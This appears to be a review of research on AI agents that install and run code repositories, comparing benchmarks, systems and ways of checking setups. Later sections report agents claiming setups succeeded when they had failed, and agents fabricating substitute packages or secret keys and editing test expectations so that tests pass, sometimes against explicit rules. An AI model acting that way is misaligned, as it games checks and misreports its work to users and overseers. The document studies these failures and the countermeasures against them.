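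The agent then installs a dozen other packages, downloads the weights and starts the program, which crashes when it imports A. The error message names A, although A hasn't changed since the first command. Reinstalling A doesn't help. Going back to NumPy 1.26 fixes A but makes B crash, and an agent that looks only at the latest error will install NumPy 2 again, which brings back the error in A.

To get out of this loop, the agent has to consider both requirements together. Running `pip install A B "numpy<2"` makes pip look for a release of B that accepts NumPy 1, probably the one the maintainer was using. If there isn't one, the agent can look for a newer A, run the two packages in separate environments, or change the code. The Python version can also get in the way. NumPy 1.26 has no prebuilt package for Python 3.13, so pip would try to compile it, which needs a compiler and may still fail.

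*SetupX* describes the same pattern in real repositories, where a fix seems to work but causes a conflict several steps later, after other attempts have obscured it. One example is FHEMPY, a smart-home project that uses the installer Poetry, which records the exact version of every package in a lock file. When a conflict in that file stopped the installation, the agent Repo2Run tried similar commands several times and then switched to pip, which ignores the lock file. The package versions drifted from the recorded ones, and more errors followed.

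### Trying again and undoing mistakes

One of the first installation agents, Installamatic, searches a repository's documentation, writes an installation recipe, and revises the recipe if it fails. According to Eliseeva and colleagues, Installamatic set up 21 of the 40 popular Python repositories in its own test set.

The EnvBench test set is much harder because it excludes every repository that the fixed scripts could handle, leaving 329 in Python and 665 in Java or Kotlin. The best agent, which used GPT-4o and a command line, set up 6.69% of the Python repositories and 29.47% of the Java and Kotlin ones. *EnvAgent* (2026) introduces a later benchmark of 54 repositories with the same name.

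The Python figure understates the agent's ability because a repository counts as set up only if a code checker finds no unresolved import anywhere in it. Scripts written by experts met that standard for only 66.7% of a sample of 30 repositories. But the best automated approach met it for 10% of the same sample, so the agents of early 2025 were still far behind people.

*You Name It, I Run It* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2024) describes ExecutionAgent, which relies on revising its commands. It first collects hints from the project's continuous-integration files and a web search, and gets general advice on the programming language from a model. It then runs one command at a time, using the output to choose the next. A model summarizes any long output first. After 40 commands without success, the agent records what it has learned and starts again, up to three times in all.

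Using GPT-4o-mini, ExecutionAgent ran the tests of 33 of 50 well-known projects, at an average of 74 minutes and $0.16 per project. In Bouzenia and Pradel's per-project results, eight of the nine projects it failed to build contain C or C++ code, compared with 24 of all 50. This code usually has to be compiled on the user's machine, so it depends on compilers and system libraries that a Python or JavaScript project often doesn't need.

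A failed command leaves damage that neither revising commands nor starting again removes. To undo such damage, Repo2Run saves a snapshot of the container before any command that might change it. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Repo2Run restores the snapshot if the command ends with an error code. Once the project's tests are ready to run, it turns the commands it has kept into a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for rebuilding the same container, and checks that the Dockerfile works.

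In its developers' own evaluation, Repo2Run built 86.0% of the environments, where success meant that the tests could run, even if they failed. The older tool pipreqs, which lists packages by reading a project's import statements, built 6.0%. Import statements name packages but don't specify their versions or the system libraries they need.

Restoring the last snapshot wouldn't fix the NumPy conflict. The command that installed B exited with code 0, so Repo2Run would keep its result. When the program crashed later, Repo2Run would return to the state just before the crash, which would already include the wrong NumPy.

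SetupX lets the agent go back further. It saves a snapshot each time the agent tries a repair from its store of past fixes, and keeps the snapshots in order. If the agent decides that several attempts haven't helped, it can discard them all and return to an earlier state, but it still has to work out which step caused the problem.

### Remembering what worked

Many repositories fail in similar ways, but Repo2Run and ExecutionAgent carry nothing over from one repository to the next. SetupX stores past repairs in a database. Each entry contains the error messages it applies to, an explanation, commands to run, and a record of how often it has helped. The entry for a Poetry conflict like FHEMPY's includes advice not to switch to pip. According to its record, SetupX had recommended this entry 63 times, with 37 successes and 15 failures.

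When something goes wrong, SetupX finds the ten entries that best match the situation, favouring those that have helped before. A model then reads them and selects up to three. Without this last step, and with irrelevant entries mixed into the database, SetupX set up 81 of 100 repositories, one fewer than with no database.

EnvPilot looks for advice before anything has failed. A model reads the repository's files and writes questions about problems that seem likely, such as how to make PyTorch 1.8 work with Python 3.9. EnvPilot searches 667 stored repairs for answers and gives the agent the ten best. Chen and colleagues extracted these repairs from logs of earlier installations, excluding the repositories in their test set.

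In one example, an agent without this memory tried to install Nuxt, a web framework. The operating system's installer gave it version 12 of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and the agent never got the tests to run. With the stored repairs, which showed that Nuxt needed version 20 and had to be built before testing, the agent succeeded.

*BootstrapAgent* stores what it learns about a repository in a folder called `.bootstrap`, which contains scripts to install the project, diagnose problems and check the result, as well as notes on errors it has already solved. With this folder, Claude Code's median setup time fell from 346 seconds to 250.

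Creating the folder takes a median of 24.6 minutes, so by a rough calculation 15 agents would have to use it before it saved time overall. This could be worthwhile for a popular repository, but hardly for one that a single user wants to try once. Someone also has to keep the folder up to date, as with a README.

### More languages, and what the scores mean

Repo2Run handles only Python, but RepoLaunch (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), built at Microsoft, works in many languages and on both Linux and Windows. One agent reads the configuration files and picks a container with the right language already installed. A second agent installs the dependencies and compiles the code, and can search the web when it gets stuck. A third checks the tests and sends the work back if most of them fail.

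RepoLaunch with GPT-5 built 120 of 152 repository versions when it started from ready-made containers, but only 102 when it started from a plain copy of Linux. Without web search, it built 109.

These are the main results for the 2026 systems, each with a rival on the same test set:

| System | Test set | Model | Success | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetupX | 100 Python repositories from EnvBench | Qwen3.5-Plus | 92% | Claude Code, 73% |
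| EnvPilot | 112 tasks in nine languages | DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0% | SWE-agent, 62.5% |
| RepoLaunch | 152 repository versions in eight languages | GPT-5 | 78.9% | SWE-agent, 62.5% |
| RepoLaunch | The same 152 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.8% | SWE-agent, 81.6% |
| BootstrapAgent | 212 repositories from three older test sets | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.9% | HerAgent, 84.4% |

Scores from different test sets aren't comparable. The teams use different repositories and models, and they define success differently. EnvPilot requires the tests to run to the end, even if some fail, while RepoLaunch requires most of them to pass. SWE-agent scored 62.5% on two of the sets, but the match is a coincidence.

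SetupX's 92% doesn't mean that EnvBench has become easy either. SetupX chose 100 repositories with usable tests, rated 44 of them low in difficulty, and replaced EnvBench's import check with a different one. Claude Code ran on Qwen3.5-Plus, like every other system in that comparison, so its 73% doesn't show how well it works with Anthropic's models. SetupX also scored 92% with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at about ten times the cost.

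All of these teams tested their own systems, and the rankings sometimes differ in other tests. RepoLaunch easily beat SWE-agent in Li and colleagues' tests, but in Chen and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek-V3, an earlier version of RepoLaunch built 62 of the 112 projects and SWE-agent built 70.

ExecutionAgent's results changed even more. Chen and colleagues ran it with the same model, GPT-4o-mini, on the 50 projects from its original evaluation, and it succeeded on nine instead of 33. They point out that this test set doesn't fix each project's version, so the projects have changed since 2024. Different settings may also explain some of the gap. An installation agent's score can evidently depend a great deal on when and how someone measures it.

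Chance also affects the scores. Chen and colleagues ran EnvPilot three times, and it scored between 69.6% and 77.7%. Without the stored repairs, it scored between 59.8% and 64.3%. The repairs therefore seem to help, but a difference of a few points between two systems that were each run only once is weak evidence that one is better.

Newer models have raised the scores considerably. SWE-agent is a general-purpose framework with no special features for installation, yet with Claude Sonnet 5 it built 124 of Li and colleagues' 152 repository versions, slightly more than RepoLaunch built with GPT-5. RepoLaunch's lead over SWE-agent shrank from 16 points with GPT-5 to 9 with Sonnet 5.

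### What matters most

*BootstrapAgent* reports what happens when its developers remove one part of the system at a time. These are the success rates on the three test sets:

| Version | Repo2Run set (122) | ExecutionAgent set (50) | Installamatic set (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 95.9% | 84.0% | 95.0% |
| No initial survey of the repository | 76.2% | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| No repair guided by error traces | 26.2% | 18.0% | 40.0% |

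An error trace records what ran and where it failed. Without repair based on these traces, success on the Repo2Run set fell by 69.7 points, from 117 repositories to 32. So the first attempt at an installation is usually wrong, even after the system has read the README and configuration files. Skipping that reading also lowered success, but by much less.

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the error messages. The version without repair had a single attempt, while the complete system could retry, so some of the drop could come from losing the extra attempts. Separating the two effects would require testing a version that retried without seeing the errors. Those retries would probably not help much, though, because an agent that doesn't know what failed has little basis for choosing which command to change.

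EnvBench suggests that feedback helps an agent only if it reveals the problem. With GPT-4o, an agent that could run commands set up 29.47% of the Java and Kotlin repositories, compared with 8.57% for a single call to the model. On Python repositories, the agent did only slightly better, at 6.69% against 5.47%. A Java project normally has to compile before it runs, and the compiler reports a missing package immediately. Python usually reports one only when the program reaches the line that imports it, so an agent can finish a Python installation without seeing that a package is missing.

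### The repositories that still fail

BootstrapAgent failed on 15 of its 212 repositories. Its developers blame missing information, such as the Python version, and files that contradict each other, both of which can start the agent in the wrong environment. After several rounds, it may try repairs that only silence the latest error, such as skipping a dependency, guessing a version number, or making the final check easier.

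One of SetupX's failures began in a similar way, even though the repository specified its Python version. ERPNext, a business program, and the framework it runs on required Python 3.14, but the container had 3.11. The agent installed Python 3.13 and an older release of the framework compatible with it. Both packages then imported without errors, so the installation looked sound. But the agent hit 171 errors when it tried to collect the tests, and it never got the database running.

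Chen and colleagues examined the 25 tasks that EnvPilot failed in its best run. They attribute 15 to problems with the programming language's own tools. In one, the agent used Rust 1.75 for a project that needed a newer version. In another, from Nuxt, it installed the right package manager but didn't update the list of folders where the system looks for commands, so later commands couldn't find it. Four failures came from mismatched compiled libraries, as with the video player mpv, and four from restrictions in the container. In the last two, the agent misjudged the type of project. It mistook PHP's source code, which is written in C, for a Go project.

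Other installations fail because the machine is too small or the time limit is too short. Li and colleagues sorted RepoLaunch's failures on a much larger collection of GitHub repositories, mostly with a model whose labels differed somewhat from their own. Each command had a 30-minute limit. Among the failed builds of C and C++ projects, only 5.8% failed because the agent couldn't install a dependency, while 61.2% ran out of time or memory. Li and colleagues expect most of these builds to succeed with more time and a larger machine.

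## When an agent says the repository works, is it right?

A false success is harder to notice than an installation that runs out of time, because the agent or its framework reports that the repository works even though it doesn't do what the user asked. The photograph program nearly caused a false success when it printed that all the processing was done but left the output folder empty.

How often this happens depends on what the agent accepts as proof.

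### Six checks, from weak to strong

Agents and researchers mostly rely on six checks. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The installation command finishes without an error.
2. Every import resolves on paper. A program reads the code and looks for an installed package to match each import statement, without running anything.
3. The test tool can list the project's tests. It has to load the test files to do this, so their imports really run.
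4. The tests pass.
5. A command from the documentation runs.
6. A real task or experiment gives the expected result.

The invented bird repository can pass one check and fail the next. Suppose its installation command finishes with exit code 0, but the list of packages leaves out one that `audio.py` uses to read recordings. The import check finds that the package is missing, and the agent installs it. The check can now resolve every import, but Python crashes when it loads the package because the machine doesn't have a system library that the package needs.

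The agent installs the library, and the test tool lists all 40 tests. Half of them fail because they use sample recordings that must be downloaded separately. With the recordings in place, all 40 pass. But to save time, the tests use a tiny substitute network and never load the real weights, so they pass even though the README's command, `python main.py robin.wav`, still crashes.

The agent finds a weights file online, and the command prints a species name. But the file comes from an older version of the project that listed the species in a different order, so the program labels the robin a heron. Only testing the program on recordings of known birds would reveal the error.

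*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar ranking with three levels: the dependencies install, the tests run, and the main program runs. The paper's own installation system reached the first level on 23 of 24 C and C++ projects, the second on 20 and the third on 17.

The standard at each level is low. One successful command is enough, and printing the program's version number can count as a test. The system also chooses the commands itself. With the video player mpv, it reached the top level after creating missing scripts and test media. Creating a video is a reasonable way to test a video player, but an agent that can supply whatever is missing may pass a check that the repository should have failed.

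The order isn't strict either. A documented command can work while many tests fail, for instance when the tests need a database that the command doesn't use.

### How far the checks disagree

The *SetupX* study found that three installation tools' own signs of success, such as an exit code of 0, gave success rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher than a separate check of the same 100 repositories. Two agents carry out the check. The first looks for faults by importing the main dependencies, trying commands from the README and running the tests. The second tests each alleged fault with one or two commands of its own, and the repository fails if it confirms any of them.

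EnvBench's tool had the widest gap. After it finished, 90% of the repositories passed a static import check, but only 38% passed when the first agent tried the imports inside the container. Failed imports may not explain the whole difference, because 38% is also the tool's overall pass rate in the study, which also depends on documented commands and tests.

Both agents that reach the verdict run on Qwen3.5-Plus, the same model that did the installing, so they could miss the same errors. SetupX could also have an advantage over its rivals, because its developers designed the verdict and the system makes similar checks while it works. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that exit codes and static checks prove little than that SetupX is the best installer.

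*Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger check, but still not a very strong one. It accepts failing tests, which is reasonable because a project's own bugs may cause them. But Robin Matter points out in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* that the released code runs `pytest --collect-only`, which loads the test files and lists the tests without running any. If the evaluation used the same check, Repo2Run's 86.0% is the share of repositories whose tests pytest could list.

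An agent can stop before checking that a repository works. For the TerminusDB client, which needs a live server, the agent Qwen Code started the server and listed 1,499 tests but didn't run them. SetupX started the same server and ran the integration tests; 122 passed and five were skipped.

Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, measured both listing and passing on 200 Python repositories, most of them chosen because they were hard to set up. Every agent used the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. Graph2Env is their own system.

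| System | Repositories whose tests could be listed | Average share of tests that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Graph2Env | 81.0% | 59.3% |
| Claude Code | 71.5% | 50.3% |
| SetupX | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| SWE-agent | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| RAT | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| Repo2Run | 42.5% | 34.7% |

The two columns measure different things, so the difference between them isn't the share of false successes. A repository where half of the tests pass counts fully in the first column and as half in the second. Some tests may also fail because of bugs in the project, which no installer could fix.

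Still, most of the failing tests in Graph2Env's environments suggest that setup was incomplete. Errors that mainly occur when a service such as a PostgreSQL database isn't running made up 55.6%, and errors typical of missing settings such as environment variables another 21.9%. Listing the tests doesn't start any services, so it can't reveal either problem.

Where the check takes place matters too. Pan and colleagues rebuilt every environment in a fresh container from the agent's recorded instructions. Claude Code failed the listing check on 57 repositories, and for 22 of those the container couldn't be built. Claude Code had checked its work only in the container it was modifying. Graph2Env, like BootstrapAgent, replays its instructions from a clean start before it accepts them, and only one of its containers failed to build.

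### Research code with a hidden check

*DeployBench*, published in June 2026, uses the strongest kind of check. Its 51 tasks come from research published between 2008 and 2025: 25 in AI, 19 in computer systems and seven in scientific computing. The agent receives a paper, its code and a new virtual machine without graphics drivers, and has 10 to 60 minutes to set everything up. It can't use Docker, so it has to install everything directly on the machine.

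Afterwards, a hidden program runs a small version of one of the paper's experiments. It first searches the logs for common failures, such as missing packages, compilation errors and crashes. If it finds none, it checks for the results the experiment should produce. The benchmark's developers wrote a setup script for each of the 51 tasks and confirmed that all of them could pass.

One task uses AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model by training a small number of extra parameters. The hidden check trains a model for three steps on 64 examples and looks for new output files, including one that only AdaLoRA's parameter allocation produces. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the AdaLoRA package, tried it on a toy model, reported success and stopped. The real experiment then crashed immediately because the `huggingface_hub` package, which the toy model didn't need, was missing.

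These are the results for the five models, all running in OpenHands:

| Model | Tasks solved | Runs the agent ended itself | Failures among those runs | Failures reported as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 31 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 28 | 15 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 32 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 45 | 42 | 17 |

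*DeployBench* reports 181 failed runs. Agents ended 102 of them themselves, and the other 79 ran out of time or steps. Matter cites the paper as finding that agents stopped too early in those 102 runs because they believed the setup was complete, but they claimed success in only 60. In another 32, they described the setup as partial, which is a fair warning to the user. GPT-5.4-Mini gave this warning about SILT, a storage system from 2011, after failing to adapt SILT's code to a modern library.

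Reports of success were unreliable overall. Of the runs that agents ended themselves, 59 passed the hidden check, and one of those had a partial report, so at most 58 claims of success were right and 60 were wrong. Results differed widely between models: the repository passed in 20 of the 25 runs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended itself, but in three of the 45 that GPT-5.4-Mini ended. Reports of partial success were much more informative, since 32 of 33 came from runs that failed.

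Most agents had tested something before they stopped. GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro ran a real script, program or training command in all 32 of their failures of this kind, but it was the wrong one or less demanding than the hidden check. Only GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok-4.20 sometimes relied on trivial checks, such as importing a package or displaying a help message. In 99 of the 181 failed runs, the generic log search found nothing wrong, and only the check written for that task exposed the problem.

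This is partly because the agents were instructed to confirm the setup with a simple test, such as a small demo, and not to run the paper's full experiments. They also didn't know which experiment the hidden check would use. GPT-5.3-Codex's toy model arguably met the request as written, though a careful engineer would probably have tried the paper's own training script for a few steps.

The agents also sometimes failed to recognize that a repository worked, or at least didn't stop in time. Fifteen runs passed the hidden check despite reaching a time or step limit.

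DeployBench tested each model in only one framework, and none of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may solve more of the tasks, but that wouldn't by itself make them less likely to report success on the tasks they still fail.

### A package that the agent can't obtain

Every DeployBench task has a solution, but in November 2026 Matter reported what agents do when a task has none. Four invented repositories each need a package that the agent has no legitimate way to get. One package requires a password, another is on a company's internal network, the third is available only through a vendor's own channel, and the fourth is on a server whose security certificate the machine doesn't trust.

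The tests need the missing package, so they can pass only if the agent writes a substitute or changes the tests. Matter calls this fabrication. If the bird repository's audio package were unavailable, for example, an agent could write a module with the same name that returns ten seconds of silence for every file. Tests that checked only the length of a recording would pass, but the program couldn't identify any birds.

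In SetupX with Qwen3.5-Plus, all 16 runs without a rule against substitutes ended in fabrication, compared with 15 of 24 runs with such a rule in the prompt. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But all 12 runs with the rule in a later experiment also ended in fabrication, so the rule may help less than the first comparison suggests.

Putting the rule in the repository's documentation barely helped. Agents fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs when the rule was in CONTRIBUTING.md, compared with all 24 when that file contained neutral text. Many never opened the file. When the framework showed them the file at the start, 9 of 12 runs still ended in fabrication.

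Some agents discussed the rule and then broke it. One noted that it wasn't allowed to write a substitute, but wrote one anyway after failing to reach the package server. It described this as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

The same thing can happen in real projects. Matter added a security test to nonebot2, a chatbot framework. The test depended on a secret key the agent didn't have. SetupX's agent invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the test's expected answer to match. But in three other real projects, Matter removed a component available from a public source, and SetupX restored the correct one each time.

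SetupX checks its work more thoroughly than most installers, yet it still accepted setups with fabricated packages as successful. Running the tests can't expose a substitute that the agent wrote to make them pass. Someone has to check where the package came from or try a task that needs the real package's behaviour.

These results don't show how often agents deceive users, because Matter counted a run as fabrication whenever the tests passed at the end, even if the agent described the substitute in its final message. Developers also often write substitutes for unavailable packages when they test software. The harm comes when someone takes the passing tests as proof that the real package works.

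### Giving the agent a way to report failure

Matter then built a simpler agent to find out what prevents fabrication. Each condition had 16 runs per model, split between two repositories with unobtainable packages. The table gives the number of runs that ended in fabrication:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
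| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with substitutes explicitly forbidden | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule, reporting tool, and an end to the run after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only countermeasure. The general policy also had no effect on its own, perhaps because it forbade fake data without mentioning packages. The agents did much better once the instructions named the exact behaviour to avoid.

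Qwen3.5-Plus also needed a clear way to stop. With only the direct rule, it fabricated the package in three runs and used up all 60 steps in the other 13. When it also had a reporting tool that ended the run, it reported failure in 15 runs and reached the step limit in one. These measures did not prevent legitimate work. The agents correctly set up a third repository, whose dependencies were available, in every run.

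The samples are too small to rank the best conditions: zero cases out of 16 isn't reliably better than two or three. The results also cover only two models and two kinds of missing package.

The combination that worked best was harder to transfer to existing frameworks. Without it, 15 of 16 runs in each of SetupX and Repo2Run ended in fabrication, again with Qwen3.5-Plus. Adding the rule and a text command for reporting problems reduced the number to seven in SetupX, but all 16 runs in Repo2Run ended in fabrication. In SetupX, the number fell to zero when the model could choose every action, including the report, through its built-in tool-calling format.

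The same change left 13 cases of fabrication in Repo2Run, which stresses passing the tests in its prompt and repeats that goal after every step. The fabrication stopped only when Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder. Matter made both changes at once, so the experiment can't show which had more effect.

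## Do repository maps and selective reading solve the problem?

Wang and colleagues built the RepoMaster framework in response to their diagnosis. It tries to make more attempts succeed by controlling what the model reads. It first gives the model a repository map, a compressed description of the repository's structure, and then shortens whatever the agent opens.

### How RepoMaster builds its map

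Given only a request, RepoMaster can search GitHub for a suitable repository. It looks at the candidates' READMEs and star counts and checks the best three. In one published example, a search for code that detects eye disease in retinal images, it compared five repositories and recommended the only one with a reported test score. It ruled out another because the page didn't load. GitTaskBench supplies the repository, so its scores don't measure how well RepoMaster searches.

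RepoMaster then discards every file that isn't Python source code and parses the rest. From this it builds a tree of the folders, files, classes and functions, as well as a call graph and a module dependency graph. These are too large to show the model in full, so RepoMaster scores each module (a single Python file) on six features:

- Dependency: how central the file is in the module dependency graph. RepoMaster measures this with PageRank, which gives a file a high score if other files import it, especially if those files score highly themselves.
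- Complexity: how many branches and loops the file has, and how deeply its functions are nested.
- Usage: how often other files import it and call its functions.
- Semantic: whether its names include words such as `main`, `core` or `config`.
- Documentation: how long and complete its built-in description is.
- Git history: how many times developers have changed it, and how recently.

The module's score is the sum of the six, up to a maximum of 10:

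$$I(m) = \min\left(\sum_{i=1}^{6} s_i(m),\ 10\right)$$

The invented bird repository has four Python files. `main.py` imports `sources.py` and `models.py`, and `sources.py` imports `audio.py`. RepoMaster's version of PageRank gives the file it is scoring twice the starting weight of the others, then multiplies the result by 10. If every import counts equally, `models.py` gets a dependency score of about 3.43.

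For complexity, RepoMaster divides the number of branches and loops by 50, so ten of them add 0.20. Methods indented by one level add 0.06. Wang and colleagues describe the other four features without exact formulas, so this example uses assumed scores of 0.5 for usage, 0 for names, 0.3 for documentation and 0.4 for history. The total is 4.89.

RepoMaster then scores each class:

$$J(c) = I(\mu(c)) + \frac{|F_c|}{\max_{c'}|F_{c'}|} + \frac{\text{Calls}(F_c)}{\max_{c'}\text{Calls}(F_{c'})}$$

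Here $\mu(c)$ is the module that contains the class, $|F_c|$ is the number of methods in the class, and $\text{Calls}(F_c)$ is the number of calls to those methods that RepoMaster finds in the repository. The second and third terms each compare the class's count with the highest count for any class.

Suppose `LargeNet` has four methods and `SmallNet` has two, and RepoMaster finds one call to `LargeNet`'s methods and three to `SmallNet`'s, all in old demonstration code. `LargeNet` scores 4.89 + 1 + 0.33 = 6.22, and `SmallNet` scores 4.89 + 0.5 + 1 = 6.39. RepoMaster therefore ranks `SmallNet` higher, even though the program never uses it. The program selects `LargeNet` through a line in `settings.yaml`, a file RepoMaster discarded at the start because it isn't Python.

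RepoMaster shows the model the top ten classes, so the order wouldn't matter if there were only two. In a repository with hundreds of classes, a gap this small could determine which ones the model is shown.

In large repositories, the formulas could also give more weight to a file's number of `if` statements than to its place in the dependency graph, unless the file is a major hub. PageRank scores for all the files add up to 1, so in a repository with 204 files, the GitTaskBench average, a typical file gets only about 0.05 points for dependency, but it can get up to 1.3 for complexity. PageRank also favours files that others import, whereas a user often needs the entry script, which other files rarely import. Extra points for names like `main` partly make up for this.

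### What the model sees

The starting context consists of the complete README, followed by short summaries of the 20 highest-scoring modules, the source code of the ten highest-scoring classes, and a list of paths to other important files. RepoMaster therefore supplements the README, so any mistake in the README also reaches the model.

During the task, the agent can open individual files, classes and functions, trace calls and imports through the two graphs, or search by keyword. When the material for one step exceeds 8,000 tokens, RepoMaster shortens it by keeping only selected parts of the code, splitting long text files into 1,000-token pieces and keeping the four most relevant, and removing the middle of long logs.

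The 8,000-token limit is only about 4% of Claude 3.5's context window, so the window didn't require such heavy cutting. Wang and colleagues trim logs on the grounds that commands and errors tend to appear near the beginning or end. That may not hold for a program like the photograph one, which carries on after a crash. In a long log, RepoMaster could remove the record of the crash and keep the reassuring final message.

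The seven-run photograph log comes from RepoMaster, so it also shows what the map can and can't do. The starting context for this repository identifies `run.py` as the main entry point, which answers the agent's first question. But it doesn't mention `detection.py`, the script that crashed, perhaps because `run.py` starts that script as a separate command. (The printed context may be shortened, since it summarizes only eight modules.)

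### The results on GitTaskBench

Wang and colleagues compared RepoMaster with OpenHands and SWE-agent, using three models released between August 2024 and March 2025:

| Model | Framework | Completed | Passed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | RepoMaster | 75.92% | 62.96% | 154,000 |
| Claude 3.5 | OpenHands | 53.70% | 40.74% | 2,883,000 |
| Claude 3.5 | SWE-agent | 41.67% | 22.23% | 456,000 |
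| GPT-4o | RepoMaster | 48.14% | 40.74% | 250,000 |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 21.30% | 14.82% | 765,000 |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | 17.58% | 10.19% | 276,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | RepoMaster | 61.11% | 44.44% | 255,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | OpenHands | 45.37% | 26.85% | 4,750,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | SWE-agent | 18.52% | 12.04% | 414,000 |

With Claude 3.5, RepoMaster completed 41 of the 54 tasks, meaning it delivered a usable file, and passed 34. OpenHands completed 29 and passed 22. Each framework therefore had seven tasks where the file was usable but not good enough. RepoMaster did better because it got more repositories to produce an output, but 13 of its 20 failures were still tasks it couldn't complete.

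Wang and colleagues highlight a 95% reduction in tokens, but that figure compares RepoMaster with OpenHands, which used far more tokens than SWE-agent. Compared with SWE-agent, RepoMaster used about 66% fewer tokens with Claude 3.5 and only 9% fewer with GPT-4o.

The size of RepoMaster's lead is also uncertain. A second table in the same paper still shows it ahead, with identical results, but gives different results for the other two frameworks. OpenHands with Claude 3.5, for example, passes 24.07% of the tasks in that table instead of 40.74%. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

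With GPT-4o, much of RepoMaster's lead could come from the time limit, as with EnvX. Wang and colleagues' figures for OpenHands match the ones Ni and colleagues got with ten minutes per step. When OpenHands gets 20 minutes, RepoMaster's lead shrinks from 14 tasks to three. Wang and colleagues don't list a time limit among RepoMaster's settings, so it isn't clear which comparison is fairer. The two papers also share several authors, so RepoMaster's developers helped to design the test.

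### Machine-learning competitions

The second benchmark, MLE-R, consists of 22 tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Typical tasks are recognizing dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. The agent has to train a model and submit its predictions, and it gets a medal if its score would have earned one in the original competition. Wang and colleagues used RepoMaster's search to choose a repository for each task, and all three frameworks had to use that repository.

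RepoMaster with Claude 3.5 made valid submissions on 21 tasks (95.45%), compared with 10 (45.45%) for OpenHands with the same model. The claimed 110% improvement over "the strongest baseline OpenHands" comes from this comparison. But the strongest baseline in the table is SWE-agent with GPT-4o, which made 12 valid submissions (54.55%), and RepoMaster's improvement over that result is 75%.

A valid submission can still be useless. On the taxi task, RepoMaster with DeepSeek V3 had an error score of about 1,065, compared with 3.6 for the median competitor. Medal counts are more informative than counts of valid submissions. RepoMaster with Claude 3.5 won six medals, while neither rival won more than one with any model.

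It is harder to tell how much the repositories contributed to these results. In the one competition log that Wang and colleagues print, the agent had to find cancer in microscope images. It wrote that it understood the repository, then created a new training script, which produced a valid submission file after the agent fixed two bugs. The log doesn't show the script, so the agent may have borrowed from the repository or written everything itself.

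Wang and colleagues also describe a GitTaskBench task that required estimating a person's posture in three dimensions. OpenHands made about 140 attempts and failed. SWE-agent treated each error separately and ended up with a crude substitute for the repository's method. RepoMaster finished in fewer than 20 steps. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate RepoMaster's strengths, so it is weak evidence about typical tasks.

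### Taking RepoMaster apart

To find out what the map and the selective reading contributed, Wang and colleagues removed parts of RepoMaster and ran GitTaskBench again with GPT-4o:

| Version | Completed | Passed | Tasks passed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete RepoMaster | 48.14% | 40.74% | 22 | 250,000 |
| No structural analysis | 46.29% | 38.88% | 21 | 274,000 |
| No exploration tools | 44.44% | 35.18% | 19 | 284,000 |
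| No shortening of what the agent reads | 46.29% | 38.88% | 21 | 265,000 |
| None of the three | 29.62% | 24.07% | 13 | 112,000 |

When either the structural analysis, which includes the graphs and the scores, or the shortening was removed, the agent succeeded on one fewer task. Without the exploration tools, it succeeded on three fewer. On a benchmark with 54 tasks, differences this small could easily be chance.

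The agent solved nine fewer tasks when everything was removed, more than the five lost in the separate tests. The mechanisms probably overlap, so an agent without a map can still find its way with the exploration tools, and vice versa. Together they seem to help, though the evidence for any one of them is weak.

But the stripped-down agent still passed 24.07% of the tasks, well above the 14.82% for OpenHands and 10.19% for SWE-agent with the same model. RepoMaster passed 14 more tasks than OpenHands, and it still passed five more after Wang and colleagues removed every mechanism the paper proposes. Something else must explain the remaining lead, such as the prompts, the time allowed or the software RepoMaster is built on.

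The token counts are even harder to attribute to the mechanisms. Without any of them, the agent used 112,000 tokens per task, less than half as many as the complete system and 85% fewer than OpenHands. Wang and colleagues say this is because the agent gave up early, which is plausible given its lower pass rate. Even so, RepoMaster's saving over OpenHands can't come mainly from shortening what the model reads, because turning off the shortening raised token use by only 6%.

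The test also doesn't show whether maps help most in code with the most links, as they should if tangled dependencies are the obstacle. Wang and colleagues observed that agents tended to need the two graphs in complex repositories and could rely on the folder tree in simpler ones, but the paper doesn't break down the results by repository.

### Maps with newer models

Later studies test maps more directly, though on bug fixing, where the environment is already installed. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* compares two agents that use the same model, GPT-5.1-codex. LocAgent navigates a graph of the code, while Codex mainly uses keyword search. For each of 274 bug reports, the agents had to name the functions that needed changing. Codex's first five guesses included all of those functions in 83.2% of cases, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent. The two frameworks differ in other ways,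 but the result shows that an agent can do well without a graph.

The same study then gave Codex some of the graph's information as code comments, without changing how it searches. A program wrote these comments, which list, for example, the functions that call the one below. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.4%, and token use increased by about 10%. Adding more detailed links, such as where each function gets its data, used more tokens without further improving accuracy.

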